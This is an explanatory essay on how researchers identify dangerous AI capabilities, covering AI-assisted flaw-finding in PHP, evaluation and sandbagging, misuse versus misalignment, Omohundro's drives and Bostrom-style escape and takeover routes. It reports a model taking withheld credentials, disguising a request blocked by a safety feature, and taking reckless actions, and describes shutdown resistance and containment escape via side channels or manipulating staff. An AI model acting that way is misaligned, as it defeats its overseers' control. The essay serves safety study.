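# Dangerous capabilities that AI systems could inherit from human intelligence, and how to anticipate them

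## What is a dangerous capability?

A dangerous capability is an ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that would allow severe harm if someone misused the system or if the system pursued harmful aims of its own. Examples include breaking into computers, manipulating people, helping to build a weapon, and escaping from the computer the system runs on. Humans can already do most of these things. Since 2008, researchers, and later AI companies and governments, have listed such abilities so that testers can look for them in new AI systems before the harm happens.

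"Severe" here means harm on the scale of the examples in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023): tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or the outbreak of a war between states. Bad tax advice from a chatbot does far less harm, so it does not belong on lists of dangerous capabilities.

### One skill, two uses

Finding flaws in software is a good first example because attackers and defenders already use AI systems for it. Every large program contains mistakes, and a few of them let an outsider do things its developers never meant to allow. Programmers call such a mistake a vulnerability, and code that takes advantage of it an exploit.

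In August 2026 the security firm Calif used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to help find a vulnerability in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of the world's websites. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a team at Google's security company Wiz independently found the same flaw and a second one weeks later, also with AI models. The flaws would have let an attacker run code on almost any server that used PHP, without logging in. OpenAI had paid for Calif's audit. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the company then spent two months preparing protections with PHP's maintainers and several security companies before the announcement. The maintainers released the repairs on 21 October. A defender with this skill finds a flaw, fixes it and tells everyone to update.

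Calif needed software that could read code and notice where it goes wrong, and an attacker with the opposite aim can use the same capability. In November 2026, Google's threat researchers reported on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, the software on it compared popular website programs before and after each security fix, worked out what the fix had repaired, wrote an attack and launched it against sites that still ran the old version. No human approved the attacks. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that Google has seen both organised hacking groups and ordinary cybercriminals take up AI tools.

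It is harder to say how much of the skill comes from the model and how much from the person. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes finding a real flaw in six hours with two free AI models. The flaw was in an add-on that runs on more than 40,000 websites, and one of the models had helped him choose what kind of software to search. Calif's researchers drew nearly the opposite lesson from their work on PHP. They had used only generally available models, and they thought their knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model.

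Both accounts may well be right, since Otto was looking at a small add-on and Calif at one of the most widely used programming languages. Researchers use the word uplift for how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI system than without it. If Otto had meant harm, his uplift would have been close to total. Experts seem to get some uplift too. PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years but at first weren't concerned about it, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. Researchers working with AI turned it into working exploits in two weeks, according to the same site's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*.

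### From an ability to a harm

An ability causes harm only when someone or something uses it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks that a system can perform, and how competently it can perform them, in specific conditions. This definition doesn't cover how likely the system is to use an ability harmfully, which researchers call its propensity. For example, two models that are equally capable of writing exploits have different propensities if one refuses a request to attack a stranger's website and the other complies.

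An affordance is something a system's surroundings let it do, such as reach the internet, run programs, spend money or log in to an account. A model without a network connection can describe a flaw in a bank's website and write code to exploit it, but it cannot send that code to the site.

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how an actor, human or AI, would turn an ability into harm. Suppose a criminal wants to use an AI model to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom. The model must be able to find a flaw in the hospital's software and write an exploit for it (capability), and it must comply with his request (propensity). Either he or the model needs a route into the hospital's network (affordance). The hospital must also have neglected its updates, and the intrusion must go unnoticed for long enough to do damage. If any of these conditions is not met and the criminal finds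 no way around it, the attack fails.

The danger of a capability can depend heavily on its surroundings, as the PHP case shows. When the flaws became public, 73% of PHP installations ran versions too old to receive support, which helped attackers. But an attacker also had to know the exact version and build on the target machine, so many administrators made attacks harder, without any change to an AI model, by stopping their servers from announcing these details.

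A model can still be dangerous, though, if it lacks some of the abilities an attack requires. Shevlane (2023) points out in *An early warning system for novel AI risks* that the user can supply some of them and get others from hired workers or a different AI system. For example, a model that finds software flaws but writes poor exploits is still useful to a criminal who can write good ones.

So far, the ability to find many software flaws has not led to much harm. The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* cites Google's finding that hackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the vulnerabilities found in the first half of 2026, even as monthly disclosures roughly doubled. It also cites the more than 129,000 verified flaws that an Anthropic project for defenders found between April and July. These figures support the distinction between capability and harm,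 but they are weaker evidence of safety, because the percentage counts a flaw in an obscure program the same as one in PHP, where a single flaw exposes tens of millions of servers.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI draws the same distinctions. It requires companies to examine a model's propensities and affordances as well as its capabilities, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code's appendix lists offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight among the capabilities, and lawlessness and discriminatory bias among the propensities, according to the law firm BCLP. The code uses "propensity" rather broadly, since it also applies the word to plain unreliability.

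Shevlane and colleagues justify listing capabilities alone with a rule of thumb that treats a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic because a model's affordances and propensities can change. Its affordances can change quickly when a customer connects it to the internet or to a company's accounts. Its propensities can change if a user finds a prompt that gets around its refusals, or if a thief copies the model and retrains it. Capabilities are harder to remove, and attempts to make models unlearn them have had little success so far.

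One drawback of the rule is that it would classify a model as dangerous even if nobody ever did harm with it. A company that withheld the model in response would also deny access to people like Calif's researchers. However, the rule requires only strong controls against misuse and strong evidence that the model behaves as intended, so the company would not have to withhold it.

### Models, agents and tests

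The lists mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability at the time. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, used nearly the same definition. A model can stop being a frontier model when more capable models are released.

A model by itself only produces output, such as text, in response to a request. An agent is a model connected to tools and run in a loop, so it can carry out multi-step tasks by making a plan, taking an action, looking at the result and continuing from there. In 2023 the UK paper noted that agents struggled with most tasks and often got stuck in loops. The software on the server that Google examined was an agent that worked round the clock.

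An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might test for the ability in the PHP case by giving a model a program with a known flaw and seeing whether the model finds it. Other evaluations test propensities, such as whether a model resists being shut down.

Elicitation means using better prompts, tools or further training to get a model to show its full ability in a test. It matters because a low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester failed to bring it out. The UK paper noted that researchers and users often discovered abilities that tests before release had missed, and that simple changes, such as asking a model to reason step by step, could improve performance a good deal. Calif's experience suggests the same worry, since a tester who knew little about PHP might have given the same model the same code, found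 nothing, and concluded that the model could not do it. A model may also sandbag, or perform below its real ability during a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes test results harder to trust.

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind ties each threshold to a score on a set of test tasks and forecasts when a model will reach it, so that the safeguards are ready in time. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated their plans for managing the risks from dangerous capabilities.

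### Misuse and misalignment

A dangerous capability can lead to harm in two ways, which Shah and colleagues distinguish by which actor has the bad intent. In misuse, a person directs the system to cause harm, while in misalignment, the system pursues aims that its operators did not intend. The agent on the open server is a case of misuse because its operator set it up to attack, even though no human approved the individual attacks. It would be misalignment if a company asked an agent to tidy up some code, and the agent found a flaw in the company's own systems and used it to gain access that nobody had granted.

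Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system *knowingly* causing harm against its developer's intent. They use "know" broadly enough to include a bias that the system merely absorbed in training, so applying the definition doesn't require deciding whether an AI system has beliefs in the way that a person does.

The same list of capabilities can serve for both misuse and misalignment because the ability is the same whoever directs it. A model that can break into a hospital's network for a criminal may also be able to escape the machine its developer confines it to. Misuse and misalignment can also occur together. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, out of the company's computers.

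The nine capabilities listed by Shevlane and colleagues do not all matter equally for misuse and misalignment. Weapons acquisition matters most obviously for misuse, while a model's knowledge of whether it is being tested matters mainly for misalignment. The two risks also need different remedies. To prevent misuse, a company can vet its customers and train the model to refuse harmful requests, but vetting customers does not stop a system from causing harm on its own. For that case, Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and propose treating the system as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring.

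Some harms fit neither description. An AI agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. Shah and colleagues call this a mistake. They call harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems structural risks. Testing a single model for dangerous capabilities reveals little about mistakes or structural risks.

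### What a list is for

Shevlane and colleagues warn that a company could train a general-purpose model and unintentionally end up with one skilled in deception or hacking. No one can test such a model for everything it might do, because people can ask it to do almost anything. A list of dangerous capabilities helps testers decide where to look before a model's release, when the company can still delay or restrict the release, or add safeguards. Developers of most products can learn from accidents, but Shah and colleagues argue that with harms this large, AI developers cannot wait for the first accident before deciding what to do.

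Somebody therefore has to choose the entries early, and the choice involves judgement. Shevlane and colleagues left out many generally useful abilities, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, although both would help an attacker. A list that included everything would not help testers, but leaving out too much is worse, because testers may never check for an ability that isn't listed. The UK government's paper said in 2023 that the average performance of models improves fairly predictably as developers use more computing power, but that nobody could reliably predict which specific new abilities a model would gain. The usefulness of a capability list depends on how well people can predict what belongs on it.

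## Why might AI systems acquire the dangerous abilities that humans have?

One way to guess which abilities belong on a capability list is to start from what humans can do. The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans break into computers, gather money and manipulate one another mostly by using general abilities, such as reasoning, planning and language.
2. Developers train AI systems to acquire these general abilities, because they are useful.
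3. A system with a general ability can apply it to harmful tasks as well as useful ones.
4. Therefore, AI systems can acquire dangerous abilities that nobody tried to give them.

The conclusion gives no reason to expect a particular ability by a particular year, and it leaves open whether a system would ever use that ability.

### How much do humans owe to general ability?

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, collects examples of human hacking in an article on how AI systems might take power. In 2010 the Stuxnet virus destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, although the machines had no internet connection. Thieves later stole $624 million from Ronin Network, a cryptocurrency network, and nobody noticed for six days. Humans can't have evolved a special ability for such attacks, because computers are less than a century old. The attackers must have used abilities,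 such as careful reading and planning, that humans have for other reasons.

The premise is less certain for manipulation, because humans have always lived among other humans and may well have evolved specific talents for reading faces or noticing lies. An AI system with good general reasoning might lack those talents, or it might achieve the same result another way.

Scholars also disagree about how much power general ability brings. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain had given humans enormous power over nature, and that a machine far more intelligent than humans might gain a similar advantage over them. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, rejected this inference in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), pointing out that brains had grown much more before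 humans appeared without any comparable gain in power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligent machine and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't rule over them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that machines could have advantages much larger than an elephant's. A scientist who thought a million times faster than a human would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Davis had already objected that speed only saves time, since a slower machine could do the same work if its owner waited. But speed matters in a conflict, because a defender who needs a century to respond to an hour of work will lose. MIRI concedes that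 a fast thinker might have to wait for slow physical equipment, such as a particle accelerator. That limit matters much more for developing a new weapon than for hacking, which is mostly done on computers.

Another objection, which Davis does not make, is that humans owe their power more to culture than to individual intelligence. A brilliant person who grew up alone could not write a computer virus, because hacking depends on knowledge that thousands of other people discovered and passed on. Bostrom partly agrees. He thinks humans' mental advantage mattered because it made them better at transmitting culture. If human power comes mostly from culture, making a machine slightly cleverer than a human may not achieve much.

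However, developers train language models on a large part of the culture that humans have written down. A new model therefore starts with much of the cultural knowledge that the objection treats as decisive. Training does not give it unwritten knowledge, or the money, contacts and trust that a human criminal can draw on. The objection is a good reason to doubt that intelligence alone brings power, but a weaker reason to doubt that a language model could learn to hack.

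### Do AI systems acquire the same abilities?

Developers try to give their systems general abilities, but the results don't match the human pattern. Anthropic gives an example in its April 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. Given an unpublished machine-learning problem, the model rediscovered four of the five main insights, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 found two. Judging from a simplified version of the problem, Anthropic estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to think of, test and implement the insights that Mythos Preview found.

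But Mythos Preview was poor at judging the quality of its own ideas, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, mainly because it did not seem close to replacing the company's research scientists. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

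Davis had criticised Bostrom for treating intelligence as a single quantity, and results like these support him. MIRI accepts that AI systems will be strong in some areas and weak in others, as chess computers already were. Many mental abilities tend to go together in humans, so an employer can learn something about a candidate's reasoning from her programming, but the same inference is much less safe for an AI model.

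This unevenness makes the human comparison a poor guide to timing. It doesn't make the abilities less dangerous, though. A model could become an expert at finding software flaws while it still failed at ordinary office work, and someone who waited for a complete artificial human before worrying would notice too late. (AI systems may also acquire abilities that no human has, which a comparison with humans would miss altogether.)

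### Imitation, by-products and persistence

An AI system could inherit dangerous abilities by imitating human text. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, including security manuals, accounts of frauds, negotiation advice and novels about ruthless people. The model can predict how a swindler's letter continues better if it represents how the swindle works, and it can then write such letters by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text.

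Models absorb patterns that their developers never chose. Shah and colleagues give the example of C4, a widely used collection of web text that tends to discuss Arab people more negatively than others. Models trained on it reflect this bias. Shah and colleagues also describe a model that read facts about an imaginary AI assistant and could then act as that assistant, without any training examples of the assistant at work.

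Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) reports that, in an internal test, Mythos Preview ran a simulated business like a cutthroat executive. It turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and threatened to cut off the supply to control prices. Businesses have long used these tactics, and people have written a great deal about them. But the test can't show whether the model imitated what it had read or worked out from the rules of the simulation that threats were profitable.

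Dangerous abilities can also be by-products of useful skills. Programming is the clearest case, since defenders and attackers look for the same mistakes in code, as they did with PHP.

Mythos Preview is the best-known example of a model that found and exploited software flaws at close to expert level. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of the model, called its cyber capabilities "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". Anthropic's security researchers wrote on their blog that they had not explicitly trained the model for these skills, which had followed from general improvements. The article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* makes the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. The two claims differ because repairing security flaws is part of ordinary programming, so a model could practise on such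 flaws without anyone intending to teach it hacking.

Anthropic's main evidence in the announcement is that Mythos Preview also had the highest scores of any model on a range of programming tests. We would expect those scores if the dangerous abilities were a by-product, but also if Anthropic had trained the model specially for them. The system card adds that Anthropic's index of general capability rose faster than its earlier trend with this model, though how much faster depended heavily on the method. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the training data.

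If Anthropic's account is right, general programming skill carries over surprisingly far to finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI separates finding flaws from writing exploits for them. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, which is close to everyday debugging. The clearest jump was in the more specialised job of writing exploits, where Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend.

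Training can also produce dangerous behaviour by rewarding persistence. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that gives up at the first error message scores nothing, while one that tries another way sometimes succeeds. If the scoring checks only whether the model completed the task, training rewards it for getting around rules it should respect as well as for getting around faults.

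Anthropic saw behaviour like this when its staff used early versions of Mythos Preview. Some versions searched a computer's memory for login details and obtained some that the company had withheld. In another case, a safety feature stopped the model from starting a program with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the request and tried again. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all in early versions. The company was fairly confident that the model had been trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal.

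Anthropic had also noticed reward hacking during training, a loosely similar behaviour in which a model scores well in a way the developer did not want. It had not known whether this behaviour would carry over to real use. In June 2026 the company reported that a later model, Mythos 5, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to further a user's goals, and that the model's internal activity indicated awareness that these actions broke the rules.

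These observations make it plausible that training for persistence teaches models to get around restrictions. However, nobody tested this by comparing Mythos Preview with an otherwise identical model trained without reinforcement learning. Human programmers also work around restrictions and write about it online, so imitation may explain part of the behaviour.

### Can text about dangerous AI make AI dangerous?

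Models learn from text that includes decades of science fiction about murderous computers and, more recently, a large technical literature on how AI systems might deceive their developers. Shah and colleagues worried in 2025 that this could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a model learns that powerful AI systems misbehave and then misbehaves too. They cited an experiment in which training on documents about reward hacking led a model to do it.

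*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this idea by training four language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, which is small by current standards. One model trained on ordinary web text. Another trained on the same text with most discussion of AI removed, along with text about evil robots and similar characters. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total. These documents described AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one model's set and well in the other's.

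The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it either follow the developers' specification or be secretly loyal to the model's own values. The researchers had written artificial documents to match only some of the questions, so they could test whether any effect would spread to the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer.

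| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents about misbehaving AI had a small effect, and none on the held-out questions. A model answering at random would choose the misaligned answer half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The filtered model did better on both sets of questions, which is better evidence that ordinary text about AI does some harm. The good examples had the largest effect and worked much better than removing the bad ones.

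The further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot reduced these differences but didn't remove them. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI also ended up behaving better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct later, though some of the harm lasted when they added such documents only late in training.

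These results cover only what small models choose on a questionnaire. The models were too weak to carry out a deception over many steps, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training and measure how much the results varied by chance. The experiment measured propensity rather than capability, so it doesn't show that training on text about a rogue AI makes a model more capable of acting like one.

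### Ability without the motive

Humans want money, status and safety partly because natural selection favoured ancestors who pursued them. Language models were not shaped by natural selection, so a model might learn exactly how swindlers operate without acquiring a motive to take anyone's money.

Davis thought that knowledge of human morality would help make AI safe. He argued that a machine would need to understand what people consider right and wrong in order to manipulate them. If it understood this, he saw little reason why it should be difficult to get it to behave accordingly. MIRI answered that a person can understand a stranger's motives without acquiring them. MIRI meant this as a warning, but the point is also reassuring, because a model can likewise understand greed without becoming greedy.

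A stronger claim is that a system can predict humans without pursuing any goals. For example, a program can forecast burglaries without committing them. Similarly, a language model that has only been pretrained can continue a saint's diary or a blackmailer's letter, but it seems wrong to say that it has either writer's aims.

This is a good objection to treating every language model as a schemer, but it is weaker when the model is an agent. If the model controls a computer, the computer may carry out what the model predicts a character would do next. After training models to predict text, developers also train them to complete tasks. The objection also doesn't apply to misuse, because a criminal who uses a model can supply the motive himself.

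Motives might also arise without evolution. Researchers such as Steve Omohundro and Bostrom have argued that almost any goal gives a system some reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Training may also produce something that looks like a human motive. According to *Overview*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, repeated failure activated internal patterns that Anthropic's researchers associated with negative emotions, and in some cases the model took a forbidden shortcut when the pattern for "desperate" peaked. This suggests that a pattern linked to a human emotion can influence what a model does, though it doesn't show that the model felt desperate.

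A more capable model can be more dangerous even if its motives are better. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to much more dangerous places. People gave the model harder tasks and more access, and watched it less closely.

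### Would human-level ability be enough?

Bostrom's scenarios involve machines far more intelligent than people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems could be dangerous without being that intelligent. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he calculated how many copies of a human-level system its owner could run.

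He took his framework from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated the computing power that such a system would need. Computing power is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Karnofsky assumed that developers would build the system around 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ FLOP, and that running one copy at the level of a human worker would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The rest is division:

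10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work

Since 10¹⁶ seconds is roughly 300 million years, an owner who used as much computing power to run the system as to train it could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky put at 5 billion. He expected the number of copies to grow as they earned money to rent more computers and found ways to run more cheaply.

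The number of copies depends heavily on the two inputs, though it would be very large under either Karnofsky's or Cotra's assumptions. Karnofsky assumed that running a copy would take about a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. With her figure and the same training run, the owner could run only about 30 million copies. But Karnofsky also deliberately assumed an early arrival, and he noted that Cotra's central assumptions taken together would give a higher total than his.

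It is harder to say what the copies could do. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, unlike three hundred million people with different experience, so a defence that works against one copy may work against them all. If the model's abilities are as uneven as those of Mythos Preview, every copy will be bad at the same things. More copies also don't make a laboratory experiment run faster.

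Karnofsky also explicitly assumed that the copies would be hostile and cooperate with one another, because he wanted to ask whether such an attack could succeed before asking why it would happen. The calculation is therefore not evidence that AI systems will attack anyone.

A reader who commented on the 80,000 Hours article doubted that AI systems would cooperate with one another, even if they were hostile to humans. If AI systems gathered power slowly, the reader argued, other systems with different goals would appear in the meantime, and each might see the others as its greatest threat. AI systems also need electricity, which gives humans an advantage in an open conflict. Karnofsky thought a balance of power among AI systems would not help if they shared an interest in uniting against humans. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether systems built by different companies for different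 purposes would take the same side.

Karnofsky argued that the copies could survive people switching off their computers. They could persuade or pay humans to rent servers for them, or break into a company's computers and hide there while they appeared to do their normal work. These plans require skill at persuading people, getting money or hacking, so a large number of copies would be much less dangerous if the model were bad at all three.

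## How have researchers drawn up lists of dangerous capabilities?

Researchers have drawn up their lists in several ways. Some asked what abilities an AI system would need to pursue almost any goal. Others started from human abilities, expert judgement, or records of real attacks. The method largely determines which abilities are listed, and so which ones testers look for.

### Starting from goals

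Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal could still behave harmfully. His example was a robot that only wants to play chess. He set out the reasoning in a talk that he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. If the chess robot is intelligent in this sense, several things follow:

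- If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so it has a reason to stop them.
- Energy, space and computing power would help it play better, so it has a reason to get more of them. Nothing in its goal tells it to care who loses them.
- A better algorithm would improve every game it plays from then on, so it has a reason to improve itself.
- If someone gave it a different goal, it would play less chess in future, so it has a reason to protect its goal from changes.

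None of these steps depends on chess, so Omohundro expected the same tendencies in almost any sufficiently powerful system. He called them drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

Omohundro also argued that such systems would become more consistent over time. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever and never be better off. A system that could inspect and rewrite itself would have a reason to remove circular preferences like these. He thought it would end up acting like the rational agent of economics, which weighs the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest total.

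Most of the drives are propensities, not capabilities, so a tester still has to work out which abilities a system would need to act on them. Omohundro predicted that the chess robot would try to break into other machines and copy itself. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he explained that the loss of one copy matters less if others are running elsewhere. This gives the robot a reason to hack, but it doesn't show that it would be good at hacking.

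Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal means nothing outside the set of options it searches. More computing power lets the program look further ahead, but only among chess moves, so it will never consider hiding the power cable.

This seems right about ordinary chess programs. It is much less convincing for an agent that can run commands on a computer, because such an agent can copy a file or open a network connection. So whether the drives are worth worrying about depends a good deal on which actions are available to the system.

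An advantage of the goal-based method is that it doesn't assume AI systems resemble humans. Its main weakness is that it leaves out misuse. Weapons don't appear among the drives because a chess robot has little reason to develop a nerve agent, but a terrorist might ask a model to develop one.

### Starting from human powers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises what each is for:

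- Intelligence amplification: making itself more intelligent.
- Strategising: achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- Social manipulation: winning support and persuading people to release it.
- Hacking: stealing money and hardware, and escaping human control.
- Technology research: creating weapons, surveillance tools or space transport.
- Economic productivity: earning money to spend on the takeover.

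Humans have all six skills to some degree, but Bostrom counted a skill as a superpower only if the system substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. His list is useful for safety testing only with a lower threshold, because a model that could hack as well as a skilled criminal gang would fall short of Bostrom's definition but could still shut down many hospitals.

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, used the list to consider how a system might escape containment, meaning the technical limits that keep it inside the environment its operators chose. They took the system's likely motives from Omohundro and its possible abilities from Bostrom. A system good at strategy and hacking could plan an escape through flaws in the software that confined it. One good at technology research might also find side channels,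 which are unintended ways to get information in or out, such as varying its own power consumption to send a message. A skilled manipulator could trick a member of staff, and a system with other superpowers could make tempting offers or threats.

The guidelines sort protective measures by how much they slow the work down. Light containment uses ordinary tools such as firewalls. Medium containment slows the work somewhat by adding measures such as extra real-time supervision or wiping, between runs, what the system has learned about its researchers. Heavy containment might limit the system to answering a few yes/no questions. Babcock and colleagues expected researchers in a competitive race to reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind.

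They weren't sure that Omohundro was right about motives, but they argued that his theory would still be useful as an upper limit on the difficulty of the problem, since a superintelligence bent on world domination is close to the worst case. Assuming the worst makes sense when designing a secure container, but it is less helpful when deciding whether a particular model is safe to release, because it doesn't show which models are more dangerous than others.

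One of their recommendations was to keep sensitive material away from the system, including books on psychology, salesmanship and computer security. Developers of language models have done nearly the opposite, since the training text covers all these subjects. The escape routes are still plausible, but withholding this material is mostly no longer an option for blocking them.

Lists based on human powers also tend to leave out whatever humans can't do. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog post about the same chapter, quotes Bostrom's warning that thinking of a superintelligence in human terms leads to unfounded expectations about its abilities. Yet his six superpowers don't include copying oneself, which humans can't do but software could. Omohundro's robot copies itself because his argument never mentions humans.

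Bostrom's list also arguably omits an important human power, cooperation. It covers influencing people but has no entry for AI systems working with one another. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* described three theories of what allowed humans to reshape the earth: the use of symbols, a particular kind of nested thinking, and the ability to share intentions and work together. If the last theory is right, cooperation belongs near the top of any list of human powers.

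### Starting from the human mind

The reading group's *Superintelligence 8* asked readers for strategically important mental skills missing from Bostrom's list. One commenter suggested first listing the parts of human cognition without considering their strategic importance. Drawing on memory and a textbook, *The Cognitive Neurosciences*, the commenter listed fifteen, including language processing, empathising, allocating attention, simulating future events, moral reasoning, dreaming and lust. The commenter left other readers to work out whether and why any of these would matter strategically, and whether Bostrom's categories already covered them.

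This approach is unusual because it doesn't start with a known danger, so in principle it could turn up an ability that nobody had thought to worry about. Some of the fifteen abilities are easy to connect to harm. For example, a swindler needs to guess what his victim feels, and anyone who plans a robbery has to imagine how it might go. It is hard to see a similar use for dreaming in an AI system.

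Harmful activities don't correspond to single parts of the mind. Fraud requires language, attention, empathy and foresight together, but so does teaching a class. High scores on tests of all four would therefore be weak evidence that a model could defraud anyone. An inventory of the mind's parts would probably work better as a check on an existing list of dangerous capabilities than as a list of its own.

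### Asking experts

The 2023 list by Shevlane and colleagues came from 21 authors at AI companies, universities and research organisations, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They mostly chose abilities that would help someone exert influence or threaten security, and added some that would help a misaligned system evade human oversight. The nine entries are:

- Cyber-offence: finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, making good decisions once inside, and avoiding detection. It also covers slipping subtle bugs into code while working as a programming assistant.
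- Deception: constructing believable lies, predicting their effect on people, keeping track of what to hide, and impersonating a human.
- Persuasion and manipulation: shaping people's beliefs, including towards falsehoods, and getting people to do things they otherwise wouldn't.
- Political strategy: the planning and understanding of society that an actor needs to gain and use political influence where many parties are involved.
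- Weapons acquisition: gaining access to existing weapons, helping to build new ones, or making discoveries that lead to novel ones.
- Long-horizon planning: making plans with many connected steps, adapting them to obstacles, and doing so in unfamiliar settings without much trial and error.
- AI development: building new AI systems, adapting existing ones for dangerous tasks, or making the people who do this much more productive.
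- Situational awareness: knowing that it is a model, knowing about its likely surroundings, and telling apart training, testing and real use.
- Self-proliferation: breaking out of its environment, avoiding monitoring, copying out its own code and weights, and earning money to rent computers and run many other AI systems.

Shevlane and colleagues kept the list short by leaving out generally useful skills, but they can't have applied this rule strictly. The list includes long-horizon planning, which is as useful for building a bridge as for planning an attack. They apparently thought it would add enough danger to include anyway.

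The entries also overlap. A model could break out of its environment by exploiting a software flaw, which is cyber-offence, or by winning over an engineer, which requires persuasion. A model might therefore fail a test of self-proliferation while having nearly all the capabilities it requires. Shevlane and colleagues thought the riskiest scenarios would combine several capabilities, and called for research into which combinations were the most dangerous.

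Expert judgement can use knowledge that no single theory contains, and it can cover both misuse and misalignment. But experts tend to list the dangers they already worry about. Without a derivation like Omohundro's, it is also hard for an outsider to say why the list should have nine entries rather than twelve. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that their list was not exhaustive.

Other experts have made different choices. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) discuss five dangerous capabilities: deception, situational awareness, power seeking, autonomous replication and agency. They too warn that there are many more. Three of the five closely match entries in the 2023 list by Shevlane and colleagues, who treated power seeking as a behaviour that tests of propensity should look for, rather than as a capability.

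Lists can also use the same term for different things. Grey and Segerie (2025) define deception as a mismatch between what a model represents internally and what it outputs, while Shevlane and colleagues (2023) treat it as the skill needed to fool a human. A model that told obvious lies would be deceptive by the 2025 definition but would have little of the skill on the 2023 list.

### Learning from attackers and animals

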